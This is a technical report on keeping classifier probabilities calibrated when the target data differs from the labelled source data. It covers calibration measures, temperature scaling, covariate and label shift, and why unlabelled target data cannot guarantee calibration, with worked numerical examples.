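# Keeping classifier calibration reliable under distribution shift without target labels

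## Calibration, its measures, and the ways data can shift

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. Most modern classifiers also give each class a probability, which users often rely on as much as the class itself. A classifier is calibrated when its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of the skin photographs to which it gives a 70% chance of melanoma should show melanoma. Calibration depends on the data as well as the classifier. A model that is calibrated for one hospital's patients may be miscalibrated for another's, and the second hospital may never find out, because checking requires confirmed diagnoses that nobody has collected. The distribution with labels is called the source, and the shifted distribution, where the classifier must work without labels, is called the target. The problem is to keep the classifier's probabilities reliable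 on the target.

The idea of calibration comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) reprints a table from 1920 that groups 123 rain forecasts by their stated probability. Rain followed 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49%, or 53% of them, so forecasts in that range were a little low. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. Calibrated probabilities are useful for making decisions. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, the rule that minimizes expected harm is to raise the alarm when the probability exceeds 0.8. That rule works only if events given a probability of 0.8 happen about 80% of the time.

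### Three strengths of calibration

X denotes an input, Y its true class, and f(X) the vector of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the K classes, with fₖ(X) the entry for class k. The predicted class ŷ is the one with the largest entry, which is called the confidence. Researchers use three definitions of calibration, which are equivalent only when K = 2.

Top-label calibration concerns the confidence alone. For every value p,

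P(Y = ŷ | confidence = p) = p.

Class-wise calibration makes the same demand of each class separately, whether or not it is the predicted one. For every class k and every p,

P(Y = k | fₖ(X) = p) = p.

Canonical calibration concerns the whole vector. For every class k and every probability vector q,

P(Y = k | f(X) = q) = qₖ.

Canonical calibration implies the other two, since one can average over all the vectors that share an entry. The reverse fails, and a small table in *Metrics reloaded* (2022) is enough to prove it. Suppose a three-class model produces only these six vectors, each equally often:

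| Predicted probabilities | True class frequencies |
|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.7, 0.0, 0.3 |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |

Top-label calibration holds because the confidence is always 0.6 and the predicted class is right with frequency 0.6, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, which averages to 0.6. Class-wise calibration also holds. The first class gets probability 0.1 in two rows, where its true frequencies of 0.2 and 0.0 average to 0.1, and the other values average out in the same way. Canonical calibration fails in every row because two of the three probabilities are off by 0.1, one too high and the other too low. In the second row, for instance, the first class never occurs although its predicted probability is 0.1.

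Top-label calibration can hide much larger errors. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) give an example with two equally common kinds of patient. The model predicts disease 1 for one kind and disease 2 for the other, both with confidence 0.6. The first prediction is right 20% of the time and the second is always right, so average accuracy is 60% and top-label calibration is perfect, even though 0.6 is far from the accuracy for either kind of patient. They found a milder version in a real network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Among predictions with confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, overall accuracy matched confidence almost exactly, but accuracy was about 0.2 for one predicted class and about 0.9 for another. They propose conditioning on the predicted class as well as the confidence, and they reserve the name "top-label"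 for that stricter version. This report uses the term in its more common sense, for the weaker property defined above.

Most research settles for weaker forms of calibration than canonical calibration because canonical calibration requires so much data. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) proves that telling a canonically calibrated model from one that is far from it takes a number of samples exponential in the number of classes. Gupta and Ramdas regard canonical calibration as infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five classes. Most of the evidence on calibration under shift therefore concerns top-label calibration, and a model that does well on this measure can still be miscalibrated on individual classes.

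### Measuring the error

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). *Binary Classifier Calibration* (2014) has an early version for two classes with ten bins; the top-label version works as follows. Sort the predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

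ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where n is the number of predictions and nₘ, accₘ and confₘ are the count, accuracy and mean confidence in bin m. Here is the calculation for ten invented predictions and bins of width 0.2:

| Bin | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 0.98, 0.90, 0.82 | 0.94, 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
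| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 | none | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The bins hold five, three and two predictions, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24.

That number depends heavily on the bins. If all ten predictions go into a single bin, the mean confidence is 0.76 and the accuracy is 0.70, so the ECE is only 0.06, because the overconfidence at the top and the underconfidence in the middle mostly cancel. Giving each prediction its own bin raises the ECE to 0.39. The accuracy in a bin of one can only be 0 or 1, so even a perfectly calibrated model would score badly.

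Both effects occur at full scale, so papers make claims that seem to conflict. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data the binned error is never higher than the true error, because errors within a bin can cancel. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is 0 and the true error is at least 0.49. On ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they recalibrated a network and measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, instead describe ECE as biased upwards, which it often is with finite data. More bins mean fewer points in each, and the noise in each bin's accuracy counts as error, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) explains. Whether the upward or downward bias is larger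 depends on the sample and the bins. The 2021 paper also found that the upward bias varies with the model's accuracy, which makes it harder to compare a source set with a shifted set on which accuracy is lower.

Berta and colleagues estimate calibration error without bins. They fit a function to correct the model's probabilities on one part of the data, then measure how much it lowers a suitable loss on the rest. If the model is already calibrated, no such correction lowers the loss on average. The estimate is, on average, no higher than the true calibration error, so a large value is evidence of miscalibration, while a small one could reflect a poor correcting function. Like ECE, the method needs labels from the distribution being evaluated.

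Two other scores appear in almost every comparison. The Brier score is the mean squared distance between the probability vector and the true label, with the label written as a vector that has 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ (fₖ(xᵢ) − yᵢₖ)².

The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average negative log of the probability assigned to the true class. For the predicted probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the Brier score is 0.14 and the NLL is 0.36 when the first class is true. When the third class is true, they are 1.34 and 2.30. Neither score requires bins, and both are proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

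They do, however, measure more than calibration. Let cₖ(x) be the true frequency of class k among all inputs that receive the same probability for class k as x does. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use a decomposition from the forecasting literature:

Brier = E‖f(X) − c(X)‖² + 1 − E‖c(X)‖².

The first term is calibration error. The last, E‖c(X)‖², is sharpness, which is high when the model separates inputs into groups whose classes are nearly certain. If half the images in a set are dogs and half are cats, a model that gives each class probability 0.5 on every image has zero calibration error by every definition above, but it is useless for telling them apart. Its sharpness and Brier score are both 0.5, whereas a model that always assigned probability 1 to the correct class would have a Brier score of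 0. Any model that ignores its input and returns the base rate of each class also has zero calibration error and is equally uninformative.

A low Brier score can also hide a calibration error. A two-class model that is always 99% confident but only 95% accurate has an ECE of 0.04. Its Brier score is about 0.10, far better than that of the constant predictor, which has an ECE of zero. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, recommend the Brier score as an alternative to ECE because it needs no bins and takes the whole vector of predicted probabilities into account. *h-calibration* (2025) rejects it as a direct measure of calibration because it also reflects other factors. This objection matters especially under shift, because shifted data are often harder to classify, and the Brier score then rises even if the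 model stays calibrated.

### Temperature scaling

Neural networks first compute a raw score for each class, the logit zₖ, and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function:

fₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

Post-hoc calibration adjusts these outputs after training without changing the network. The simplest version is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same positive number T before the softmax. For example, logits of 4, 2 and 1 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the logits become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A temperature above 1 makes the model less confident, and a temperature below 1 makes it more confident. Accuracy stays the same because the order of the classes doesn't change.

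To find T, one sets aside labelled examples that the network has not trained on, computes their logits once, and picks the T that gives the lowest NLL. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that this loss is convex in 1/T and has a single minimum as long as the model gets at least one of the examples wrong. If it gets them all right, perhaps because there are too few, the fit drives T towards zero and makes the model more overconfident. They also show that, at the best T, the NLL on the calibration examples equals the NLL one would expect if the labels came from the model's own probabilities. The procedure therefore matches one average on the calibration examples and uses no information about any other dataset.

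Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, introduced the method to deep learning. (Mattei and Loureiro trace the formula back to the statistician David Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether two-class probabilities were calibrated.) Guo and colleagues had noticed that newer networks were more accurate than older ones and also more overconfident. They compared several corrections on image and text classifiers, measuring top-label ECE with 15 bins:

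| Dataset and network | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 4.6% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 6.28% | 1.99% |
| 20 News, DAN-3 | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters, DAN-3 | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The last two rows show text classifiers, and the one on Reuters had little calibration error before correction. Matrix scaling, a more flexible correction that multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset for each class, did far worse on some of the same networks. It left the CIFAR-100 network with an ECE of 25.49%, higher than with no correction. For that network, it has to fit about ten thousand parameters from 5,000 validation images.

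These results made temperature scaling the default, but Kumar and colleagues' work on binning suggests that the errors left after scaling are larger than the table shows. Guo and colleagues also assumed that the training, validation and test data all came from the same distribution. When that assumption fails, a temperature fitted on source data can be far from the one that would calibrate the model on target data.

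### How the target can differ from the source

Let p denote source probabilities and q target probabilities. Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, define covariate shift as a change in the inputs with the relation between input and label held fixed:

p(x) ≠ q(x), but p(y | x) = q(y | x).

Moving a classifier to a second hospital with older patients would be an example of covariate shift, if patients with identical records have the same chance of disease at both hospitals.

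Under label shift the class proportions change, and the inputs within each class look the same as before:

p(y) ≠ q(y), but p(x | y) = q(x | y).

Label shift is the natural model for a disease that becomes more common without changing its symptoms. It changes the correct probability for a given input. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray appears in 60% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without. If 10% of patients have the disease, a patient with a shadow has a 25% chance of having it. If 40% have it, that chance rises to 67%. Covariate shift and label shift are different assumptions, so a correction built for one can be wrong for the other.

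The rule for assigning labels can also change, so that p(y | x) ≠ q(y | x) for reasons other than a change in class proportions. For example, if a clinic lowers its threshold for a diagnosis, some scans that used to count as healthy will count as diseased. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026), a preprint, gives a small example with the inputs held fixed, comparing CIFAR-10's single labels with the votes of about 50 people per image. The temperature that best fitted the votes was 1.26 to 1.32 times the one that best fitted the single labels, though this mismatch worsened the Brier score by only 0.002 to 0.003.

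Real shifts usually combine several types of change. In the chest X-ray task that Roschewitz and colleagues study, the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of disease all differ between the source and the target. In their histopathology task, the tissue staining changes, which alters how the images look, but the two classes stay balanced.

### What a method may see

Target labels would solve most of this problem, since one could fit the temperature directly on the target data. Researchers compute this oracle temperature only as a reference for methods that don't use target labels. Calibration is also especially valuable when labels are missing. If a model has top-label calibration on the target, its average confidence equals its accuracy there, so one could find its accuracy from its outputs alone.

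Methods differ in what data they may use in place of target labels. Some have only labelled source data and must be applied before the shift has been observed. When Roschewitz and colleagues compared training methods, they fixed each method's strength across all eight datasets, because a user could not tune it on target data that had yet to appear. Some methods in this group also use semantic out-of-distribution data, images that belong to none of the task's classes, such as photographs of textures shown to a medical classifier.

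Some practitioners have labelled data from several source domains, such as five hospitals. A domain is one identifiable distribution of data. With several domains, practitioners can measure how calibration varies across them and hold one out to stand in for the target. How well this test predicts calibration on the target depends on whether the target differs from the source domains in the ways they differ from each other.

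The remaining group has labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, which is the setting of Park and colleagues and of Pampari and Ermon. A hospital is in this setting once it has stored some scans. From unlabelled inputs we can learn only q(x). If the new inputs do not look like any mixture of the old classes, we can rule out pure label shift. We can never confirm covariate shift, because the same inputs could occur with the old label rule or a new one. For example, if the hospital changes its diagnostic threshold but its patients stay the same, the scans look the same as before, and no method that uses only scans can detect that the probabilities are now wrong.

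## When a shift breaks calibration and when it does not

Without some assumption about the shift, no method can guarantee calibrated probabilities on the target, even with unlimited source data and unlimited unlabelled target inputs. This is because the same data can fit two different sets of target labels.

### Two worlds with the same data

Take the X-ray example again, with the disease in 10% of patients at the source hospital. Overall, 24% of source X-rays then have a shadow, and the disease is present in 25% of patients with a shadow and about 5% of the others. At the target hospital, 36% of X-rays have a shadow, and nobody has recorded any diagnoses. Here are two explanations that fit:

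| Target hospital | World 1: label shift | World 2: covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| X-rays with a shadow | 36% | 36% |
| Disease among patients with a shadow | 67% | 25% |
| Disease among patients without a shadow | 25% | 5% |
| Disease among all patients | 40% | 12% |

In world 1, the disease has become more common. In world 2, the hospital receives more patients with shadows, but a shadow is no stronger a sign of disease than before.

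A calibration method gets identical data in both worlds, so it must give identical probabilities. If those probabilities are calibrated, their average equals the share of patients who have the disease, and one average cannot equal both 40% and 12%. These shares are 28 points apart, so the average is off by at least 14 points in one of the worlds. The calibration error is at least as large as the gap between the average probability and the true share, so no method can get it below about 14 points in both worlds. More X-rays would not help, because this limit holds even when the share with a shadow is known exactly.

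Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, give a similar example in which the inputs of each class follow a normal distribution and every classifier has a different target error rate under covariate shift than under label shift. They also prove that the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on the target can be worked out only if the source distribution, the target inputs and the assumptions about the shift together determine q(y | x) uniquely. A method that gives any classifier top-label calibration on the target without changing its predicted classes needs equally strong assumptions, because the classifier's average confidence would then equal its accuracy on the target.

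The proof rules out a guarantee, but a method can still do well on the shifts that occur in practice. Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating accuracy on target data. It picks a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. On a range of image and text benchmarks, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that it must fail on some shifts.

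### Why covariate shift may not be enough

Assuming covariate shift rules out world 1. This solves the X-ray problem because there are only two possible inputs and both are common in the source. The assumption is much weaker for photographs and scans, because they almost never repeat exactly.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, illustrate this with evenly spaced points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all of class 0, and the target only the even-numbered points, all of class 1. Covariate shift holds, since no point has different labels in the source and the target. The two sets are so closely interleaved that a standard measure of distance between distributions is close to zero. Yet the best simple classifier on the source, which assigns class 0 everywhere, is wrong on every target point.

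The proof uses two worlds that share the same source data and target inputs. All target points belong to class 1 in one world and to class 0 in the other, so any classifier's error rates in the two worlds add up to 1. For any learning method and any sample sizes, there is therefore a world in which the error is at least 50% with probability at least one half. The theorems are about classification error, but the same two worlds also rule out calibration. The share of class 1 in the target is 1 in one world and 0 in the other, so the calibration error must be at least 0.5 in one of them.

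Ben-David and colleagues then consider two further assumptions. The first is that the source and target inputs have similar distributions, and the second is that a single classifier from a known, limited family does well on both. Adding only one of these to the covariate shift assumption does not guarantee low error. The two together guarantee it, even without covariate shift, but checking the second requires target labels.

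A wrong assumption can also make a helpful correction harmful. In another of their examples, the target inputs come from a small region at one end of the source, where all the source labels are 1. A stretch of source inputs just before that region is labelled 0. The classifier must use a single cut-off, with class 1 below it and class 0 above it, and the best cut-off for the whole source puts the entire target region in class 0. Giving more weight to the source examples that resemble the target changes the prediction there to class 1. This reduces the target error from 100% to almost zero if the source labels still apply, but raises it from zero to almost 100% if the target labels have flipped, and the available data are the same in both cases.

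The source and target in the odd and even example have no inputs in common, but Ben-David and colleagues argue that the result does not depend on this. The missing points could have a tiny probability in the source, and a realistic sample would still contain almost none of them. *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that even under much stronger assumptions, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. It also describes settings in which most of those examples can be unlabelled target inputs, so unlabelled data can be of real help.

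Another objection is that these are worst cases. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) instead average over a population of adaptation problems, all with covariate shift. They prove that the uncertainty remaining in the target labels after a learner has seen the data sets a lower limit on any learner's average error. With infinite samples, a learner can determine the labelling rule wherever the source has inputs, but elsewhere it still has to rely on prior knowledge of how such problems usually behave.

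Many adaptation methods try to get around the lack of overlap by training a network whose internal features have the same distribution on source and target. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the feature distributions match and the source error is low, but the classifier still fails on the target. The distribution of features within each class has changed, which matching the overall distributions does not reveal. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that making the inputs look alike cannot provide label information where the source has none.

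### The exact condition under covariate shift

Calibration may fail under covariate shift even if every target input could also have occurred in the source. In *Expectation Consistency Loss*, Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026) give the exact condition under which the calibration curve stays the same. This curve is the true frequency of a class at each score f(X) that the classifier outputs.

Let ηₖ(x) be the true probability of class k for input x, which under covariate shift is the same in source and target. For any score s that occurs in both,

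p(Y = k | f(X) = s) = q(Y = k | f(X) = s)

if and only if

E_p[ηₖ(X) | f(X) = s] = E_q[ηₖ(X) | f(X) = s].

In words, the inputs that receive score s must have the same average true probability in the source as in the target.

The proof is short. By the law of total probability,

p(Y = k | f(X) = s) = E_p[p(Y = k | X, f(X) = s) | f(X) = s] = E_p[ηₖ(X) | f(X) = s].

The second step holds because the score is computed from X, so it adds no information once X is known. The same two steps work for q, with the same ηₖ. Each side of the first equation therefore equals the matching side of the second, so if one equation holds, the other does too.

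Here s is the whole vector of probabilities, so this version describes canonical calibration. The class-wise version conditions on fₖ(X) alone. The top-label version conditions on the confidence and averages the probability that the predicted class is correct.

The condition is much weaker than requiring source and target inputs to have the same distribution. Their example has two classes and a single number x as input. The source inputs follow a normal distribution centred on −0.5 and the target inputs one centred on 0.5, both with variance 1. The classifier's score for class 1 and the true probability are

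f₁(x) = 1 − x²/4 and η₁(x) = 1 − |x|/2.

Both formulas give negative values when x is below −2 or above 2, so the example works only if we leave those inputs out. A score of 0.75 occurs at x = −1 and x = 1. In the source, 73% of the inputs with this score are at −1, and in the target only 27% are. The true probability is 0.5 at both points, so the true rate among inputs with this score is 0.5 in both domains. Every other score also has the same true rate in both domains, because x and −x always share a score and a true probability.

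However, this classifier is badly miscalibrated. It gives a probability of 0.75 to something that happens half the time, and its score for class 1 is too high everywhere except at 0 and 1. The theorem is only about whether the calibration curve changes. When it does not change, the classifier is calibrated on the target only if it is calibrated on the source.

Calibration error can change even when the curve doesn't, because the error also depends on how common each score is. In this example the error stays the same because source and target are mirror images, so each score is as common in the target as in the source. If the target contained only inputs close to −1 and 1, the curve would be the same, but nearly all the scores would be about 0.75, where the gap is largest. The average gap would be about 0.25, compared with about 0.09 if the target contained only inputs close to −0.2 and 0.2.

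### How a change in the mix breaks calibration

Now take a classifier that is calibrated on the source and gives a score of 0.8 to two groups of patients. In one group 90% have the disease, and in the other 70% do. If the source has equal numbers of each, the true rate is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.80, exactly as the score says. If the first group makes up only 10% of these patients in the target, the true rate becomes

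0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.72.

The score is now 8 points too high. If the first group made up 90% instead, the true rate would be 0.88 and the score would be too low. In both cases, the individual patients are unchanged and the classifier still gives them all 0.8, so the problem can't be detected from the scores alone.

This kind of failure occurs only when inputs with the same score have different true probabilities and their mix changes in a way that moves the average. The more the true probabilities differ, the larger the error can be. Here the true rate must lie between 0.7 and 0.9 whatever the mix, so the score can be off by at most 10 points. The range is much wider in Gupta and Ramdas's example, where two kinds of patient have accuracies of 20% and 100% at the same confidence. If the first kind becomes three times as common as the second, overall accuracy drops from 60% to 40%. Checking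 top-label calibration on the source would not reveal this risk.

If a classifier had learned the true probability of every input, all inputs with the same score would have the same true probability, and Pampari and Ermon note that it would be calibrated on both source and target. They also tested an imperfect classifier, a small network trained on a limited sample of synthetic data, with source and target inputs drawn from normal distributions of different shapes. They calibrated it on the source with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to frequencies. Among points with scores between 0.7 and 0.8, the share of positives was 70 to 80% in the source, as it should be, but nearly 100% in the target. Calibrating on the source could even leave the network worse calibrated on the target than no correction would.

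Large changes also occur on real images. Dong, Jiang and Yang calibrated networks on source data and compared their top-label ECE on source and target:

| Source | Target | Source ECE | Target ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postal digits and house numbers | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.5% | 16.2% |
| Paintings, cartoons and sketches | Photographs | 3.8% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet photographs | Sketches of the same classes | 1.5% | 55.8% |

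They treat all three as covariate shift, but these results don't show whether only the mix of inputs changed at each score or the relation between inputs and labels changed too. The last row is especially hard to interpret because hardly any image could be both an ImageNet photograph and a sketch, so assuming covariate shift is little more informative here than it was for the odd and even points.

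The condition can't be checked directly either, because nobody observes ηₖ. Dong, Jiang and Yang estimate ηₖ from source labels and build a training loss from the difference between the two averages. In the two-group example, one could likewise compute the new rate of 0.72 from source labels and the target mix, which is the idea behind importance weighting. Both approaches rely on the relation between inputs and labels staying fixed.

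### What each assumption allows

If the probability of each label given the input stays fixed and the source and target inputs overlap, unlabelled target inputs are enough to evaluate a classifier as well as to correct it. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) derives the formula for the Brier score and other average losses, in which the expected loss at each input is found from source data and then averaged over the target inputs.

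Other assumptions allow more to change. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) lets the class proportions and a few features change together, and proves that the shift can still be identified. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) lets the class proportions change and also allows a restricted change in the inputs within each class. It requires that every class remain present in the target and that no class's source distribution be a weighted combination of the others. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses many source domains to learn how the relevant distributions vary, and assumes that the target varies in the same limited ways.

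The table assumes unlimited data. With real samples, each step also introduces estimation error.

| Assumption | What one can do without target labels | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing with a guarantee | Does not apply |
| Source and target have the same distribution | Use source-fitted calibration as it is | Any shift that changes the calibration curve |
| Covariate shift, and the average true probability at each score is unchanged | Keep the source calibration curve, including any errors in it | The mix of inputs at a score moves towards higher or lower true probabilities |
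| Covariate shift, and every target input could occur in the source | Estimate the target calibration error and fit a correction using weighted source examples | The label rule changes, or the target has new kinds of input |
| Label shift, and no class's input distribution is a weighted combination of the others | Estimate the new class proportions and correct the probabilities | Inputs within a class look different, as with a new scanner |
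| Class proportions and a few features change together | Identify the shift and estimate the classifier's performance | Many features change at once |
| Class proportions change, with a restricted change in the inputs within each class | Recover the target relation between inputs and labels | The change is of another form, or a class disappears |
| Many source domains, and the target varies in the same limited ways | Recover the target relation between inputs and labels | The target differs in a way that no source domain did |

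## Why a temperature fitted on source data fails on shifted data

Temperature scaling needs only labelled source data and works well on that data. It is less reliable under shift because the fitted temperature depends on the model's accuracy, which a shift usually changes.

### What the fitted temperature matches

Let β = 1/T, let zᵢₖ be the logit of class k for calibration example i, and let yᵢ be its true class. The NLL over n examples is

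L(β) = −(1/n) Σᵢ [β zᵢ,yᵢ − log Σₖ exp(β zᵢₖ)].

Differentiating the last term with respect to β gives Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) zᵢₖ, the average of the example's logits weighted by the model's own probabilities at that β. Hence

dL/dβ = (1/n) Σᵢ [Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) zᵢₖ − zᵢ,yᵢ],

and at the best temperature, where the derivative is zero,

(1/n) Σᵢ zᵢ,yᵢ = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₖ fₖ(xᵢ) zᵢₖ.

Mattei and Loureiro's NLL condition, written in terms of logits, says that the average logit of the true class equals the average logit expected if the model's own probabilities had generated the labels. Guo and colleagues start from this equation and show that, of all the ways to assign probabilities that satisfy it, temperature scaling gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most spread-out probabilities.

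The labels enter only on the left-hand side, through a single average. The true class has the largest logit when the model is right and a smaller one when it is wrong, so each error lowers the left-hand side, and T has to rise until the right-hand side falls to the same value. Mozafari, Gomes and Gagné (2019), in *A Novel Unsupervised Post-Processing Calibration Method for DNNs*, describe the result as a balance in which correct predictions pull T towards zero and errors pull it towards infinity. The target data has its own version of the equation, with its own share of errors, and the source temperature is the best one there only if it satisfies that equation too.

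### The same margins with different accuracy

Suppose there are two classes and the model gives the predicted class a logit of 4 and the other class a logit of 0 on every input. If its accuracy is a, the average logit of the true class is 4a. Its confidence is σ(4/T), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), so the expected logit is 4σ(4/T). Setting the two equal gives σ(4/T) = a, or

T = 4 / ln(a / (1 − a)).

| | Source | Target |
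|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 95% | 75% |
| Best temperature | 1.36 | 3.64 |
| Confidence with no correction | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Confidence with T = 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy with T = 1.36 | 0 | 0.20 |

The model's outputs are identical in the two columns. Only the number of errors differs, and counting errors requires labels. Wrong labels in the calibration set have the same effect as real errors, and Mozafari and colleagues report that even a small share of them distorts T badly. In this example, flipping 5% of the source labels at random would raise T from 1.36 to 1.77.

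Margins vary in practice. With two classes, if mᵢ is the margin on example i and cᵢ is 1 when the prediction is right and 0 otherwise, the condition becomes

Σᵢ mᵢcᵢ = Σᵢ mᵢσ(mᵢ/T).

The usual fit of the temperature T matches accuracy to confidence with each example weighted by its margin, so errors with large margins count most. *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks* (2023) drops the weights and chooses T so that average confidence equals accuracy on a labelled validation set. Mattei and Loureiro describe that method as competitive with the usual fit. It depends explicitly on source accuracy, and it has the same weakness under shift.

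### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

Shifted inputs often lower a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. If both fell by the same amount, the source temperature would still be right on average. In the example, this would require the margin to shrink from 4 to about 1.5 on the target data.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give a lower bound on the calibration error on the target. If average confidence matches accuracy on the source, the error is at least the change in accuracy minus the change in average confidence. A drop of 20 points in accuracy and 5 in confidence therefore means an error of at least 15 points. The drop in accuracy alone is much less informative. They construct two targets with the same distribution of scores and the same accuracy gap from the source, yet the source-fitted correction has a calibration error of 0 on one and 0.5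 on the other. They also test language models that grade answers and state a probability that each answer is correct. Across eight kinds of task, the correlation between the accuracy gap and the failure of a source-fitted correction was only 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. Each test set had just 24 items, so noise could be hiding a stronger relation.

In image tests, confidence usually falls too slowly to match the drop in accuracy. Tomani, Gruber and colleagues (2020), in *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, sheared CIFAR-10 images until accuracy was close to chance. The predictions became less certain as the shear increased, but ECE rose for every calibration method they tried. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added simulated cloud to satellite and aerial images. At the highest severity, average accuracy was 15% and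 the models were still overconfident.

When the only problem is that scores have become less informative by a constant factor, a different temperature repairs it completely. Take two equally common classes, with a measurement x centred on −1 for one and 1 for the other, and normal noise of variance v. The true log-odds are 2x/v. If a worse sensor doubles v, the true log-odds halve for every x, and dividing a calibrated source model's logits by 2 makes it calibrated again. (This isn't covariate shift, because the same measurement now has a different chance of belonging to each class.)

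In *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?*, Bahi (2026) derives a result of this form for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, using each node's neighbours. In a simplified model with two classes, an input with confidence σ(t) has accuracy σ(κt) on the target, where κ depends on how noisy the features are and how often linked nodes share a class. The best temperature is 1/κ, so a model with κ below 1 is overconfident. On five real graphs, a single oracle temperature restored calibration, but Bahi could not reliably estimate it from unlabelled data. A single temperature was therefore flexible enough for these graphs, but the target accuracy needed to set it was missing.

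### One temperature for easy and hard inputs

A shift rarely affects all inputs equally. Suppose half the target images are clear and half are foggy:

| Images | Margin | Accuracy | Temperature the group needs | Confidence at the oracle temperature, 1.98 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 95% | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Foggy | 2 | 60% | 4.93 | 0.73 |

Even a temperature fitted with target labels (the oracle temperature) can leave a large error. With clear and foggy images, it makes the model underconfident on the clear ones and overconfident on the foggy ones. The average gap is 10 points, and no other single temperature does noticeably better.

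ECE can hide this problem, as in Gupta and Ramdas's example of two kinds of patient. If the foggy images had kept a margin of 4, the oracle temperature would give every image a confidence of 0.775. ECE would then be zero, although the confidence would differ from each group's accuracy by 17.5 points.

Tomani and colleagues fitted temperatures on deliberately corrupted images. This improved calibration under strong shift, but calibration on uncorrupted images became about as poor as with no correction. They suggest that one parameter can't cover the whole range from familiar to unrecognizable inputs. In Bahi's theory, however, separate temperatures for each node bring no benefit when the shift affects all nodes in the same way.

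### Confidence in the wrong order

Temperature scaling relies on the model being right more often when its margin is larger. Suppose the target data is split equally between predictions with a margin of 4, which are right 60% of the time, and predictions with a margin of 2, which are right 80% of the time. Every temperature gives the margin-4 predictions more confidence than the margin-2 predictions. The gaps between confidence and accuracy for the two groups therefore add up to more than 20 percentage points, so the average gap is above 10 points.

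With two classes, temperature scaling never changes how confidence ranks the inputs. With three or more, it can reorder some inputs, because confidence also depends on how the remaining logits are spread, but the fit does not ensure that these changes improve the ranking. Afrin and Shihab also point out that any strictly increasing correction preserves the ranking, so a good ranking on the target data is no evidence that the probabilities are calibrated.

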